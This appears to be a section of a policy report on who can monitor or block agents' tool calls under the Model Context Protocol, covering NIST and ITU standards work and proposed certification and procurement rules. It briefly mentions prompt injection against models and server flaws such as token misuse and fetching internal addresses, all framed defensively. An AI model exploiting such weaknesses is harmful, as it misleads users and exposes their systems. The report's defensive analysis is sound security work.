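*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how control of a network's hubs becomes political power. It distinguishes a "panopticon effect", the ability to watch what passes through a hub, from a "chokepoint effect", the ability to deny others its use. A main example is SWIFT, the Belgium-based service that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist funds. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected sanctioned Iranian banks. The two powers don't always go together, and agents' tool calls are a clear example.

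| Who | Can they see tool calls? | Can they cut someone off? |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of the specification | No | Only indirectly, by adding requirements that some software cannot meet |
| Registry operator | No, though it may see searches and downloads | It can block new installations, but copies already installed keep working |
| Identity provider | No, only requests for access to a server | Yes, by refusing access |
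| Gateway operator | Yes, if the calls pass through its gateway | Yes, for the same calls |
| Maker of a host | Sometimes, depending on where the host runs and what it reports | Yes, if it builds a block list into the host |

The maintainers of the specification therefore have neither power directly, because no traffic passes through the specification itself. They also cannot stop anyone from using it, since the open licence would still apply to a company they excluded from every meeting. But they can make the two powers easier or harder for others to use. In July 2026 they put tool names in message headers, which made it easier for every gateway to monitor and block calls. By leaving authorisation optional, they allowed servers to run without identity checks.

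One company can hold several of these roles. Anthropic employs a lead maintainer and makes Claude, a popular host. AWS sells the AgentCore gateway and employs Clare Liguori, a core maintainer. Such a company could support a rule that favored its own gateway or host and profit from it, much as Google's control of Chrome's extension rules affected ad blockers. To get the rule adopted, the company would need support from other maintainers or from a lead maintainer, and outsiders could at least read the proposal.

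Farrell and Newman were writing about governments, which need legal authority over a hub to exploit it. All eight platinum companies are based in the United States, so the US government has far more leverage over the main hosts and gateways than any other government. It could try to make those companies hand over records or stop serving a foreign customer. Revoking access to the protocol itself would be much harder, because a Chinese company could keep using MCP with its own host, servers and gateway. Huawei and Ant Group are already gold members of the foundation.

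### What governments are doing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has chosen to work with the industry's protocols instead of designing its own. It launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three aims: to support industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, to encourage community-led open protocols, and to advance research on agent security and identity.

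The identity work has gone furthest. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the same month, asked companies how they identify agents, how agents differ from other software and what support they were seeing for MCP. The project is considering MCP and OAuth among other standards, according to *Shaping the future of AI security* by the law firm Hogan Lovells. It does not aim to manage outside agents from untrusted sources, although NIST may add them later. For now, it is therefore more useful to a company that wants to control its own agents than to the operator of a public server that receives requests from strangers.

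NIST has since begun to publish advice, which MCP's maintainers are not obliged to follow. One NIST post, which draws on public comments on the concept paper, argues that many of the problems with agents' identities have existed in identity systems for decades, and that developers should build on existing standards. In September, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a second post in its agent identity series, followed on 27 October.

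Also in October, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) listed NIST among its new associate members. The US Army and two national laboratories had joined at the same level earlier, according to TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations*. Associates can join working groups and propose new ones, but they have no vote. NIST has no seat on the board, but it can influence the protocol through its expertise and US government purchasing.

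Bucknall and colleagues report that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology have begun to develop standards for AI agents. Governments have formal votes in the ITU, unlike in the foundation. But MCP is already in wide use, so a separate ITU protocol could fail to displace it, as OSI failed to displace TCP/IP. A standard for testing or identifying agents would have a better chance of adoption because it could work alongside MCP.

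The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers AI systems and general-purpose models but sets no specific rules for the protocols between agents and tools. Security agencies have concentrated on how organisations use agents. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely. It advised them to design systems that limit the harm a misled model can do. This advice supports strict limits on tools, regardless of who governs the protocol.

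### Free certification, warnings and procurement rules

Bucknall and colleagues borrow three measures from the history of HTTPS: free certification, default warnings and procurement rules. None of these requires the foundation's permission, but the warnings would need the cooperation of host makers or SDK maintainers.

Free certification is the most technically difficult. Let's Encrypt could automate certificates because it had to check only that the applicant controlled a domain, not that the site was trustworthy. A tool could run similarly narrow checks on an MCP server, such as whether it rejects tokens issued for another server, accepts a stranger's redirect address or fetches internal addresses on request. But it could not establish that the server would remain harmless. The Postmark package would probably have passed for 15 versions, and the operator of a remote server can change its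 code an hour after a test.

A certificate should therefore list the checks it covers. A certificate for a local server should apply to only one version, and one for a remote server should expire quickly. The checks also have to include invalid and hostile inputs, which MCP's official test suite mostly leaves out.

Warnings could reach the most people, because a few companies make the most popular hosts. But if only one server in ten has a certificate, someone who connects to ten servers will see about nine warnings and soon learn to dismiss them. Hosts should wait until certification is cheap and common, or begin by warning only about servers that fail a serious test. Bucknall and colleagues suggest putting the warnings in the official SDKs, but an SDK usually has no user interface, so the host would have to display them. If an agent is working overnight with no one there to see a warning,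 the host would have to refuse the connection or save it for later approval.

Default warnings would also give host makers more of the control that browser makers have over certificate authorities. A host maker that decided which certificates counted could harm a competitor by labeling its server unverified. Host makers could reduce this risk by accepting certificates from several independent testers, publishing their reasons for each refusal and allowing appeals.

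Procurement rules could start soonest, since a government or bank can add a requirement to its next contract without waiting for the rest of the industry. These rules would miss most hobbyists' servers, but Stein found that downloads are concentrated among servers from established companies, which are the most likely to want large contracts. Governments could begin with the servers they run themselves, including the five US federal ones that Mohiuddin says have unresolved flaws.

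Procurement rules should require results that a buyer can test, such as rejecting another server's tokens, instead of naming a product or a version of MCP. A contract that named the November 2025 version would have tied its supplier to a version that the maintainers replaced eight months later. Small developers may struggle to pay for compliance, so the rules would work better once a free testing tool existed. NIST could publish the tests, which would let buyers demand the same protections without relying on the eight companies to define them.
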